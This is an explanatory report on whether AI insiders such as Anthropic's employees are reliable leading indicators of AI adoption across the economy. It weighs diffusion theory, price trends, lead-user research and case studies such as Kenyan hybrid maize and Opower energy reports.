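# Are early adopters reliable leading indicators of how AI will spread?

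## What early adopters are and what a leading indicator must do

Early adopters are the people and firms that take up a technology well before most others. Forecasters often treat their experience as a preview of everyone else's. With artificial intelligence, the most conspicuous early adopters are *insiders*, the people who work at the companies that build AI or at the technology firms closest to them.

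In October 2026, economists at one such company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that it "could be a leading indicator" of how AI will change the organisation of work, hiring and the demand for labour across the economy (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Ten months earlier, in a more modest study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) had studied its own engineers and researchers as "some of the earliest adopters" of the technology.

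The newer claim, that early adopters are leading indicators, combines a term from the sociology of how innovations spread with one from the study of booms and recessions. A group can easily adopt early without being a leading indicator.

### The S-shaped curve and its categories

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. A chart of new adopters per year is usually roughly bell-shaped, because few people adopt at first, then many, then few again. A chart of the running total is S-shaped. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (1983) explained this pattern by peers talking to each other. If the first adopter tells two people, and each of them tells two more, adoption grows like an epidemic. Past the halfway point, adopters have trouble finding anyone who hasn't already heard, and growth slows. Rogers considered the range between about 10%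 and 25% adoption the heart of the process, and thought that beyond it probably nobody could stop the spread.

He then divided the bell curve into five categories, with cuts at the average adoption date and at one or two standard deviations from it. Standard deviation measures how widely the dates are spread around their average.

| Category | Share of adopters | Date of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | more than two standard deviations before the average |
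| Early adopters | 13.5% | between two and one before |
| Early majority | 34% | between one before and the average |
| Late majority | 34% | between the average and one after |
| Laggards | 16% | more than one after |

These percentages come from the shape of the normal distribution. Anyone who divides one at the same points gets roughly the same five numbers, whatever is being measured. Rogers acknowledged that there are no pronounced breaks between one category and the next. He called innovativeness "a continuous variable" and compared his categories to the division of society into upper, middle and lower classes. He also conceded that the scheme leaves out people who never adopt, which matters a good deal for forecasting.

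In *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990) objected that Rogers gave no empirical or analytical justification for using the same category sizes in every case. They used the Bass model instead, in which some people adopt because of outside influences such as advertising and others because of those who adopted before them. They then divided the categories where each product's adoption curve bends. Across 11 household products, innovators ranged from 0.2% of adopters (electric refrigerators) to 2.9% (steam irons), and early adopters from 9.5% (black-and-white televisions) to 20% (electric refrigerators).

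People in different adopter categories differ on average, although the categories are not proven types of person. In the research Rogers reviewed, earlier adopters tended to have more education, higher social status and larger farms or companies. Age showed no such pattern, and about half of 228 studies found no relationship between age and how early people adopted.

This report uses "early adopters" for everyone well ahead of the majority, including the group Rogers called innovators, where an AI company would belong. Rogers described innovators as people with the money to absorb failures, the technical knowledge to handle complicated tools, and friends mostly outside their own community. He described early adopters as local figures whom others copy because they are "not too far ahead of the average individual". His observation is about who has influence and does not settle whose results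 the majority will later share, but it gives some reason to doubt that the very first users resemble the rest.

### What economists ask of a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before another one, consistently enough to forecast it. New orders at factories, for example, tend to fall before output does. *Leading Economic Indicators*, a set of lecture slides on the University at Albany's website, gives a checklist: whether the lead is long and consistent, whether there are false signals, whether the series is smooth, and whether the data arrive promptly. Four requirements matter most for a claim about early adopters.

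A leading indicator needs a steady lead. If insiders reach some level of use two years before everyone else in one episode and nine years before in another, we can't use their lead to predict when everyone else will reach it. Steady leads are hard to find even in well-studied data. Geoffrey Moore (1950), in *Criteria for Selecting Indicators*, examined series he had selected because they regularly followed the business cycle, and still found wide differences in their timing. In most months between 1885 and 1940, at least a fifth of them were moving against the rest.

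The indicator must also point in the right direction. An AI developer can be a misleading indicator because it sells AI as well as using it. If demand for its product booms, it may hire more salespeople, while its customers, who use the product to handle sales, hire fewer.

Early adopters can also give false alarms. Innovators try many things, and Rogers thought it inevitable that some of those things would fail. A fair test therefore counts the technologies that enthusiasts took up and everyone else ignored, as well as those that caught on. Looking only at the successes would make enthusiasts seem reliable, because each success had an enthusiastic early group.

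Finally, a leading indicator needs a known scale, meaning a rule for converting a movement in the indicator into an expected movement in the thing it leads. The Conference Board's *US Leading Indicators* (2025) has such a rule for its index of the American economy. The index signals a recession only when weakness has spread to at least about half of its components over six months and the index as a whole is falling at an annual rate of more than 4.1%. Requiring both conditions also guards against false alarms. Measurements from inside an AI company come with no such rule, so if code per engineer doubles there, no one knows what change to expect at a bank or a hospital.

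All four requirements assume that business cycles are alike, and the Albany slides state that the concept of an economic indicator depends on this. Economists can check a candidate indicator against many past recessions. AI is spreading through the economy for the first time and has not finished, so it has no such track record. Evidence that its early adopters are a good guide has to come from other technologies, or from smaller episodes within AI's spread that have already ended.

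### Four things an early group might predict

A leading indicator must also predict something specific, and "how AI will spread" can mean at least four things. The first is adoption, or how many people or firms will use AI at all. The second is the manner of use, which includes the tasks they give it, how heavily they rely on it and how much they supervise it. The third is the gain per user, in extra output or saved time. The fourth is the effect on total output, jobs and wages across the economy. Early adopters could be an excellent guide to one of these and a poor guide to another.

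People who have adopted the same technology can differ in how much they use it. Mahajan and colleagues analysed data from a 1988 survey of subscribers to computer magazines, in which 834 of the 860 people in their sample had adopted a personal computer. The earliest adopters used an average of 4.6 of ten kinds of software, and the latest used 2.5. The earliest also spent more hours at the computer and rated themselves more expert. Part of that gap may come from practice, since some of them had a head start of up to ten years, and a survey at a single date cannot separate the effect of experience from differences between the people themselves. A count of computer owners would not show these differences. Among organisations, even the thing adopted can differ. An Open University course text reports the criticism that Rogers reduced diffusion to a decision to adopt or not. Its counterexample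 is the factory robot system, which firms do not buy off the shelf as a standard product, so two factories that have both "adopted robots" may own quite different systems.

Heavy use does not guarantee a gain. Rogers used the term *overadoption* for cases in which someone adopts an innovation that experts think they should reject. He cites a 1971 study which found that the United States had at least twice as many centres for open-heart surgery as it needed. As a result, many surgical teams operated too rarely to keep their skills at a safe level. Extrapolating from the first few centres would have missed this problem, because it arose from so many others following them.

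Much of what a firm gains from AI seems to depend on what else it changes. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Economists call such changes complementary investment, which also includes the training, data and software a firm needs to benefit from a new technology. The interviewees were Anthropic's customers, so they are not a cross-section of business. Still, if they are right, a firm that buys the same tool and changes nothing else should expect to gain less. Early users may also gain more because those with the most to gain tend to adopt first, a pattern known as selection on gains.

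The last step, from each user's gain to the whole economy, is partly arithmetic. If one worker in ten uses AI for half of their tasks and gets 20% more done on those tasks, output rises by about 1% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2). This assumes that nobody gains at anyone else's expense. A sales representative who closes more deals with AI may be taking them from a competitor, which increases one firm's sales but not the economy's output. Employment could rise or fall, because a firm whose workers produce more can either sell more or employ fewer people.

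In 2026, AI's effects were visible among insiders but not in the national statistics. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen…*, reported in July on why Peter McCrory, the economist in the title, had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Three months later, McCrory co-wrote the paper that offered Anthropic as a possible leading indicator. The two views are compatible. Effects would be visible only among insiders if the rest of the economy were some years behind, but also if the two had little to do with each other.

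Forecasters of AI itself also confuse different targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to people forecasting different targets. In a 2023 survey cited in the report, the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. The exact years deserve little trust, because a change of wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, but a gap of 69 years is harder to explain by wording. Sarma and colleagues do name one insider measure as a leading indicator, the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research, but they expect it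 to lead further growth in AI's capability rather than use by everyone else.

### Working out the lag

Even for adoption or use alone, where early adopters have the best chance of being a guide, a forecast needs more than their current position. The simplest equation for an S-shaped curve, the logistic, makes it clear what is missing:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of people or firms using AI, or of work done with AI, at time t. K is the highest share the group will ever reach (its ceiling), b is the speed of diffusion per year, and t0 is the date when the group is halfway to its ceiling. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The Bass model reduces to this curve if nobody adopts because of outside influence.

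A rearrangement makes the equation easier to use:

ln(s / (K − s)) = b(t − t0)

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share already reached to the share still to go. It rises by b every year, so the number of years a group needs to get from one level to another is the difference between the log-odds at those levels, divided by b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders use AI in 60% of their work, the economy as a whole uses it in 20%, and the economy's ceiling is 100%. The log-odds are ln(60/40), or 0.41, for the insiders and ln(20/80), or −1.39, for the economy, a gap of about 1.79. If the economy's log-odds rise by b = 0.6 a year, it reaches the insiders' present level in about three years. At b = 0.3, it takes about six. The economy would take longer if its ceiling were lower, and would never reach that level if the ceiling were below 60%.

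| Economy's ceiling (K) | Gap in log-odds | Lag if b = 0.6 | Lag if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.79 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 70% | 2.71 | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 40% | none exists | never | never |

This calculation takes only the 60% target from the insiders, and its other inputs describe the economy. Using the insiders' speed in place of the economy's missing b can cause a large error. If the insiders went from 20% to 60% in one year, their b was 1.79. Anyone who applied that figure to an economy with a true b of 0.3 would predict one year instead of six.

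Among the household products that Mahajan and colleagues studied, the length of the early adopter phase was only loosely related to the length of the phase that followed. By their fitted curves, the early adopter phase lasted 14.3 years for electric refrigerators and 4.8 for home freezers, but the early majority phase lasted 6 years for refrigerators and 7 for freezers. The order in which groups adopt may also change. Rogers describes the anthropologist Frank Cancian's theory that people of lower-middle status adopt ahead of the upper-middle while a technology is new and uncertain, because they have less to lose, and that the upper-middle overtake them by the time about half the population has adopted. If that is right, a lag between two groups can shrink and then reverse.

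The economy's own data may not reveal its ceiling soon. Suppose one economy has K = 100% and b = 0.3, and another has K = 40% and b = 0.48. Both stand at 20% today and are growing by 4.8 percentage points a year. Two years ago they stood at 12% and 11%, and a year from now both will be at about 25%. Few surveys could distinguish them. Six years from now the first will have reached 60%, where the insiders are today, and the second will have stalled at 38%.

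Some researchers estimate the ceiling from what the technology can do. Anthropic's work on AI's labour market impacts compared actual use of Claude with an estimate that large language models could in principle do 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% of those in office and administrative ones. These figures estimate what the software can do, and they will rise as models improve. K is the share of work that people will eventually choose to do with it, which also depends on cost, law, trust and whether anyone has reorganised the job around the tool. A programmer at an AI company who uses Claude all day is good evidence of how most of these factors affect other programmers at AI companies, but weak evidence of how they will affect a claims office.

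## The view that insiders show what is coming

People who treat insiders as a preview of the economy think insiders differ from everyone else mainly in adopting AI sooner. Wilmers and colleagues write that Anthropic is worth studying because it has "thoroughly molded its workflows around AI". If other employers will later have the same tools at prices they can afford, a company that already works this way is the best place to see what is coming. A survey of typical firms would mostly describe how people used older, weaker software. It would also include few workplaces with many AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.

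### Falling prices

Insiders can often use a model before its release, and they can run it in volumes that most employers would find too expensive. Their head start ends when the model goes on sale, and their advantage in volume shrinks as prices fall.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

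Prices drop fastest soon after a level of performance first appears, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later they drop at 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. This supports the case for treating insiders as a preview, because their head start shrinks fastest when it is largest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds support, reporting that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

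A price trend implies a lag between insiders and other employers. If the insiders' way of working costs m times what another employer is willing to pay, and the price falls by a factor of r each year, the wait is ln(m)/ln(r) years. With r = 13, something that costs ten times what the employer will pay becomes affordable in about eleven months.

Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the fall at 71% a year, holding constant the model's capability, speed and some other features. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months of that period.

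| Estimate | Price falls each year by a factor of | Wait if ten times too expensive | Wait if a hundred times too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4 | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Zhu | 1.7 | 4.5 years | 9 years |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Zhu tracks list prices per token (a short piece of text) across the whole range of models on sale and relates them to capability. Roodman and Bye's measure better fits an employer who wants to do what insiders do today and will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply.

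It is still a measure of test questions, though, and much of what insiders do with AI takes an agent minutes or hours. Zhu could not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. That result is weak evidence against a 13-fold fall, because Zhu's data on tasks covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data. But a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article gave a good reason to expect finished work to get cheaper more slowly. Such work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign it off. If a task needs $10 of AI and $10 of a person's time to check it, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI lowers the total from $20 to $10.77, and further falls can save at most another 77 cents.

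Cheaper AI does not mean that other employers will catch up with insiders, because buyers spend much of the saving on better models. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the average price that buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running models at the frontier has become more expensive. Insiders will have moved on by the time others can afford the tools insiders use now. They can still be a leading indicator, because that only requires others to reach the point where insiders once were.

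### Fewer barriers than electricity

A factory owner who wanted to use electricity had to buy motors and wire the building first, whereas an office worker who wants to use AI can open a browser on a computer already on the desk and type a request in ordinary English. People who expect AI to spread quickly rely heavily on this difference. If past technologies spread slowly mostly because the equipment was expensive and hard to learn to operate, other people should catch up with AI's early adopters sooner than they did with electricity's.

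Rogers's theory of diffusion gives this view some support. He argued that people take up an innovation faster when it has a clear advantage over what they use now, fits their habits and values, is easy to understand, can be tried on a small scale and has results that others can see. AI is very easy to understand and try, because a first attempt takes a few minutes. Employees can also start without waiting for a decision from their employer. How well AI fits existing habits varies far more from one workplace to another.

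In its September 2025 index of how people use Claude, Anthropic compared the early spread of AI with that of twentieth-century technologies and found a similar concentration in a few regions and tasks, but on a shorter timescale. In its January 2026 index, it reported that American states were becoming more alike in their use of Claude, while differences between countries persisted and closely followed income per person. These data cover only one company's product, but they fit the idea that AI spreads easily where people already have the devices, connections and money.

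AI can be easy to try but harder to benefit from. An employee can ask a chatbot to summarise a contract without anyone's permission, but can't decide alone that the legal department will stop reading routine contracts. Even Anthropic's customers often had to reorganise work to get the most out of its product. The comparison with electricity therefore supports a short lag in adoption more than a short lag in each user's gains.

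### Agents that do their own set-up

Holders of this view reply that reorganisation is work, and AI can do some of it. An electric motor could not rewire a factory, but an AI agent can write the code that connects it to a firm's database, convert old records into a usable format and draft the instructions for staff. As agents improve, the complementary investment that used to delay new technologies would become cheaper along with the technology. Later adopters could skip much of what the first ones had to work out by hand.

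The argument is hard to reject if AI becomes capable enough. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, and they note that some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. Such a system could presumably do most of the work of installing itself.

For agents that fall short of this, the gain depends on the part they can't do. If agents do 80% of the set-up work at almost no cost, people still have to do the other 20%, so set-up costs at least a fifth as much as before. That 20% is likely to include the slow parts, such as giving the agent access to confidential records, settling who is responsible for its mistakes, and persuading the people whose jobs will change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*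 that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a human. If that happens at a company full of experts on agents, a firm without such experts should not expect an agent to handle its own introduction any time soon.

### Lead users

Cheap tools and low barriers explain why others could follow insiders quickly, but not why they would want to do the same things. The best-developed theory of that comes from Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 1986 described a group he called *lead users*.

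Lead users face needs that the rest of a market will face months or years later, so their current problems help predict what other people will need. They also expect to benefit greatly from a solution, which gives them a reason to put effort into it, and they often build one before any manufacturer sells one. This puts them ahead even of Rogers's innovators, who are the first to adopt something that already exists.

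Wilmers and colleagues describe how Anthropic's employees had more output from their agents than they could read, so they built tools to keep track of it. A company with three agents doesn't need such a tool, but if it will have three hundred in a few years, Anthropic's improvised version is a good clue to what it will want to buy.

In *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (1988), Urban and von Hippel carried out what they called the first empirical test of the method. They chose software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in a device. Engineers were fitting more onto each board over time, so firms that already made very dense boards had problems that others could expect later. They surveyed 136 people from firms that used such software and sorted them into 38 lead users and 98 others. On average, the lead users had started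 using computer-aided design in 1973 and the others in 1980.

In his later book *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel reports that 24.3% of the sample came from firms that had built their own software. The figure was 87% among lead users and 1% among the others. The gap is partly a result of how lead users were identified, because Urban and von Hippel took home-made software as one sign that a firm expected large benefits. They got stronger evidence by asking a few lead users to specify a new system together, then asking a broader sample of users to compare it with alternatives, including their current system and the best one on the market. About four in five ranked the lead users' design first, including most of those who were not lead users.

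So people at the front of a trend could specify a product that people further back wanted. But the respondents stated their preferences from a description of the product, and all of them already used software to design circuit boards. The study is evidence that ordinary users share the needs of advanced users in the same line of work, but it did not test whether people in other lines of work share them too.

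In *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (2002), Gary Lilien and colleagues tested the method on a larger range of products at 3M, the American manufacturer. They compared five product ideas from lead-user studies with 42 from 3M's usual methods, all funded by the same five divisions. The average lead-user idea had projected sales of $146 million in its fifth year, compared with $18 million for the others.

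Those sales figures were forecasts by 3M's own staff, made before the products had been on sale for five years. Staff who had spent time on a new method may have been optimistic about its results. With only five ideas, one or two high forecasts could also raise the average a lot. I would not put much weight on the ratio as evidence that lead users foresee a market, but it does suggest that people inside a large company found lead users' ideas unusually promising.

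### Who will come to share the insiders' needs

By definition, someone is a lead user only if others will later have the same need, and heavy use alone doesn't show that they will. A person with an unusual job may use a tool all day and have needs that nobody else will ever share. The circuit-board study had independent evidence of where the market was going, because boards were getting denser across the industry. Calling AI insiders lead users requires similar evidence about other people's work.

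A software firm outside the AI industry is a favourable case for this view. Its programmers write the same kinds of code as programmers at an AI company, keep it in similar systems and can catch many errors with automatic tests. As agents get cheaper, these programmers will also have more code than they can read. They will need ways to divide work among agents, check the results and decide which changes to accept. Insiders had that problem first, and their solutions should be useful at the software firm with little change. A firm with older code or stricter customers may take longer, but its needs are much the same.

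A care home is very different because most of its staff spend their shifts helping residents to wash, dress, eat and move about. No drop in the price of text or code will create a need for them to supervise dozens of software agents while doing that. The insiders' experience could carry over to rotas, medication records and letters to families. If a care worker spends 15% of a shift on records and AI halves that time, it saves 7.5% of the shift, which is useful but leaves the rest of the job unchanged. Robots might change the rest one day, but a programmer's experience with coding agents would be a poor guide to when.

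The test therefore works better when applied to tasks than to employers. An AI company's lawyers and sales staff may be lead users for lawyers and sales staff elsewhere, even if its engineers are not. Differences between states provide a rough check. In the January 2026 index, a state's mix of occupations helped explain how much its people used Claude, and computer and mathematical work played a large part. We would expect this if the need for AI depends on the job as well as the price.

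It is harder to say whether office work will follow the insiders' pattern. Office workers deal mainly with text, and the estimated share of their tasks that language models could in principle do is almost as high as in computing. But a programmer can learn within minutes that a program fails its tests, whereas an insurer may learn only months later that it wrongly refused a claim, if the customer complains. Insurers may come to want agents as much as software firms do and still need a different way of checking the agents' work, which insiders have had little reason to invent.

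## The view that insiders mislead about everyone else

Sceptics agree that insiders get a lot out of AI but doubt that other people will get as much, partly because the conditions that make AI so useful at an AI company are rare elsewhere, and partly because the people who benefit most from a tool tend to adopt it first. If they are right, insiders' results would be a poor guide to other people's even if every employer had the same software for free.

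### Friction outside software firms

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, but expect its effects to take decades. Developers have to turn a better model into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Safety concerns, law, habit and organisation all slow this down, so the economy changes gradually even when models improve suddenly.

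Safety matters most where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly detecting patients whose doctors already suspected the illness. A failure like that gives other hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Regulation, such as the American government's supervision of medical devices, adds further delay.

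Habit slows the spread of AI even where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They are enthusiastic early adopters themselves and found that number hard to grasp. But they also report that use of these models rose dramatically with GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. The low use was therefore partly due to a badly designed menu, which designers can fix quickly.

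Organisations are harder to redesign because much of their knowledge is unwritten and each may have to work out for itself where AI helps. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI at work, found that open-source developers had shifted time from managing projects to writing code. But traditional companies often changed their organisation little, even when individual employees got more done.

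Software firms face less of this friction than almost any others. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) say software has very few regulatory barriers. They argue that AI speeds up coding, but people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Since AI has not caused mass layoffs even in software, they expect most other professions to be "even more cushioned".

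That is also an inference from early adopters to everyone else, but with early adopters as an upper limit rather than a preview. It is more convincing about speed than about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to buy much more software as it gets cheaper, which would keep engineers in work. But the number of insurance claims depends largely on how many accidents customers have, and that won't rise because claims are cheaper to process. AI could therefore cut a larger share of jobs in a claims office than at a software firm, even if the claims office adopts it years later.

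Optimists reply that AI will eventually learn whatever now holds it back. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that AI companies can pay enough people to record themselves doing any task, then train a model on the recordings. This is a good answer to the problem of unwritten knowledge, but it does not settle who is liable for a missed diagnosis. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told AI researchers that the framework applies unless some future discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. So the two sides could agree about AI's future capabilities and still disagree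 about how soon people will allow their use.

Optimists can also point out that sceptics have misjudged technologies before. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would be no more important to the economy than the fax machine. That is a fair warning to people who expect little from AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect a great deal from it, though later than the optimists do.

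### Selection on gains

Friction affects when other people adopt AI. Even without friction, there would be selection on gains, meaning that the people who benefit most from AI would tend to adopt it first and later adopters would benefit less.

Suppose AI would raise workers' output by between 0 and 40%, with workers spread evenly across that range. Using it takes money for subscriptions and time to learn, which we can measure together as a share of output. Workers adopt AI if their gain is greater than that share.

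At a cost of 30%, only people who would gain between 30% and 40% adopt. They are a quarter of the workforce, and their average gain is 35%. If the cost falls to 10%, everyone who would gain more than 10% adopts. They are three quarters of the workforce, and their average gain is 25%.

Suppose a forecaster has studied only the first group and correctly predicts that three quarters of workers will adopt. The forecaster multiplies 0.75 by 35% and predicts that total output will rise by about 26%. The true rise is 0.75 × 25%, or about 19%. The first group still gains 35%, as the forecaster measured, but the forecast is too high because later adopters gain only 20% on average.

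| Cost of using AI | Share who adopt | Their average gain | Rise in total output | Forecast using the first group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 35% | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 75% | 25% | 18.75% | 26.25% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 35% |

If people's gains from AI are spread evenly from 0 to G and adopting it costs c, the share who adopt is 1 − c/G and their average gain is (G + c)/2. As the cost falls, more people adopt and their average gain shrinks. This complicates the optimists' argument from falling prices, because AI's first users become less typical of all users as it gets cheaper.

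Optimists reply that gains don't stay fixed. Suppose that better models raise everyone's gain by half while the cost falls from 30% to 10%. Gains now run from 0 to 60%, five sixths of workers adopt, and their average gain is 35%, the same as the first group's at the start. If the models improved more than that, the first group's early results would underestimate the later average. Later adopters can also raise their gains by copying methods that the first group found by trial and error.

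The bias can also reverse because the first users may not be the people AI helps most. A review by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that on simple tasks, novices and weaker performers tended to gain more than experts. Insiders are mostly experts, so their gains on such tasks could understate other people's. But the evidence on complex tasks is mixed, and some of the novices' gains may come from pasting in the AI's answer unchanged. The review also found gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled experiments but 15% to 30% in workplace trials. Gains can therefore be smaller in ordinary work even when researchers, not users, decide who gets the tool.

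### Hybrid maize in Kenya

Researchers have studied whether selection or improvement matters more in technologies much simpler than AI. In trials at Kenyan research stations, hybrid maize and fertiliser raised yields and profits by 40% to 100%. Yet many farmers did not plant hybrid maize, and the share who did was flat for years. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Suri (2009) investigated why, using data on farming households between 1996 and 2004. About 90% of the households had planted hybrid maize at some point, so ignorance was not the reason.

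At least 30% of households switched into or out of hybrid maize from one survey to the next. This switching helped Suri estimate how much the hybrid added to each farmer's yield, including farmers who were not using it at the time. The average gain was 60%, before counting costs such as travelling to buy seed. Some farmers could gain as much as 150%, but many would gain nothing, and a few would lose.

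Farmers who planted hybrid maize every season gained a lot from it, while those who switched in and out of it gained roughly nothing after costs. Suri warned that pushing everyone to adopt a technology because its current users do well could be very inefficient, which is the mistake the forecaster made in the worked example.

But the farmers with the most to gain from hybrid maize, a small group whose gains would have been about 150%, never planted it because they lived too far from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser. The worked example gives everyone the same cost, whereas in Kenya the cost was highest for some of the people with the largest gains. Similarly, a rural clinic with one overworked doctor and no technical staff might gain more from AI than a software firm does and still be among the last to adopt it.

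Optimists can reasonably reply to the maize case that the seed hardly improved. About 70% of the plots in Suri's data grew a variety released in 1986, and later varieties had not raised yields by much. Bird (2020), in *Filling a niche*, suggests that a shortage of varieties suited to local conditions also helps explain low adoption in sub-Saharan Africa. If so, better seed could have helped farmers who gained little from the old seed. AI companies release new models far more often than maize breeders released useful new varieties, so later users of AI should have a better chance of catching up.

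### Energy reports in the United States

Suri had to estimate what non-users would have gained, but Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, could compare early predictions with later results. The company Opower worked with electricity utilities to send households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', with tips for saving energy. By February 2013 the utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

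Allcott asked how well the first ten trials predicted the other 101, a test of whether a result found in one group holds in another (external validity). The conditions for a good prediction were unusually favourable, because he had ten replications across the country, detailed data on about 508,000 households, and enough information about the later sites to adjust for differences in income, housing and heating.

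The later sites cut electricity use by 1.26% on average. Even after adjustment, Allcott's two predictions from the early trials were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about a third and a half of the actual savings. One method's prediction rose because homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials and were more common at the later sites. The adjustment made it less accurate than a plain average of the early trials.

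Some of the bias came from utilities deliberately targeting heavy users of electricity, who had the most to save and were often the first to get the reports. The rest arose without targeting. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to try the reports, and their customers also responded more. Many for-profit utilities waited until the results elsewhere looked good, then got smaller effects. Evidence from AI companies could be biased in a similar way even if nobody selects their staff for a study, because people who enjoy using AI and are good at it are more likely to work there.

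An early group would still be quite useful for forecasting if it led to an overestimate of a third or a half. But Opower's first ten sites were ordinary utilities with tens of thousands of customers. The idea had begun with an academic experiment on about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, where the effects were three to six times as large as in those first ten. An AI company's workforce is probably more like the residents of that suburb than like the ten utilities' customers.

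Allcott's percentages do not carry over to AI. Optimists can rightly point out that AI, unlike a letter about electricity bills, becomes thirteen times cheaper every year and learns to do new things. But his result does show that repeating a study among early adopters does not remove the bias. If ten AI companies all reported the same gain, that would be strong evidence about AI companies but much weaker evidence about banks.

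### The chasm

Some sceptics think the majority differs from early adopters in what it wants as well as how much it gains. Geoffrey A. Moore, a marketing consultant (not the business-cycle economist of the same name), made this argument in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991). He argued that high-technology products often stall between the early adopters and the early majority, whereas Rogers saw a continuum.

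He called the early adopters visionaries. They buy a new product to get far ahead of their competitors, and will accept an incomplete one and build the rest themselves. The early majority are pragmatists, who want a complete product that improves what they already do. They also want recommendations from other pragmatists, so sales to visionaries give them little reason to buy. A company that expects its early growth to continue may therefore expand just before its sales fall.

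Moore based this on his experience with technology companies. Marketing researchers who looked at sales data often found a dip after early growth, which they called a saddle. *Riding the Saddle* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2002) reported saddles for between a third and a half of the consumer electronics products in its sample. *Getting a Grip on the Saddle* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2011) covered ten products in 19 countries and found that saddles were common. On average they began nine years after sales took off, when about 30% of the market had adopted the product.

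These results support Moore only in part. A drop at 30% comes well after the first 16% of adopters, where Rogers's early adopters end and Moore's chasm should begin. Chandrasekaran and Tellis also found that recessions and newer technologies explained some of the dips. A saddle by definition ends in a recovery, so the studies don't cover products whose sales never recovered. The safest conclusion is that early growth often overstates the growth of the next few years, and a dip is weak evidence that a technology has failed.

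ChatGPT's early growth could have led forecasters to overestimate or underestimate its spread. It reached 100 million users in about two months, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute mainly to curious people trying something everyone was talking about. By their account, it had only about 200 million a year later. A forecast based on the first two months would have been far too high, but it would also have been wrong to treat the slowdown as a limit, because ChatGPT has since added hundreds of millions of users.

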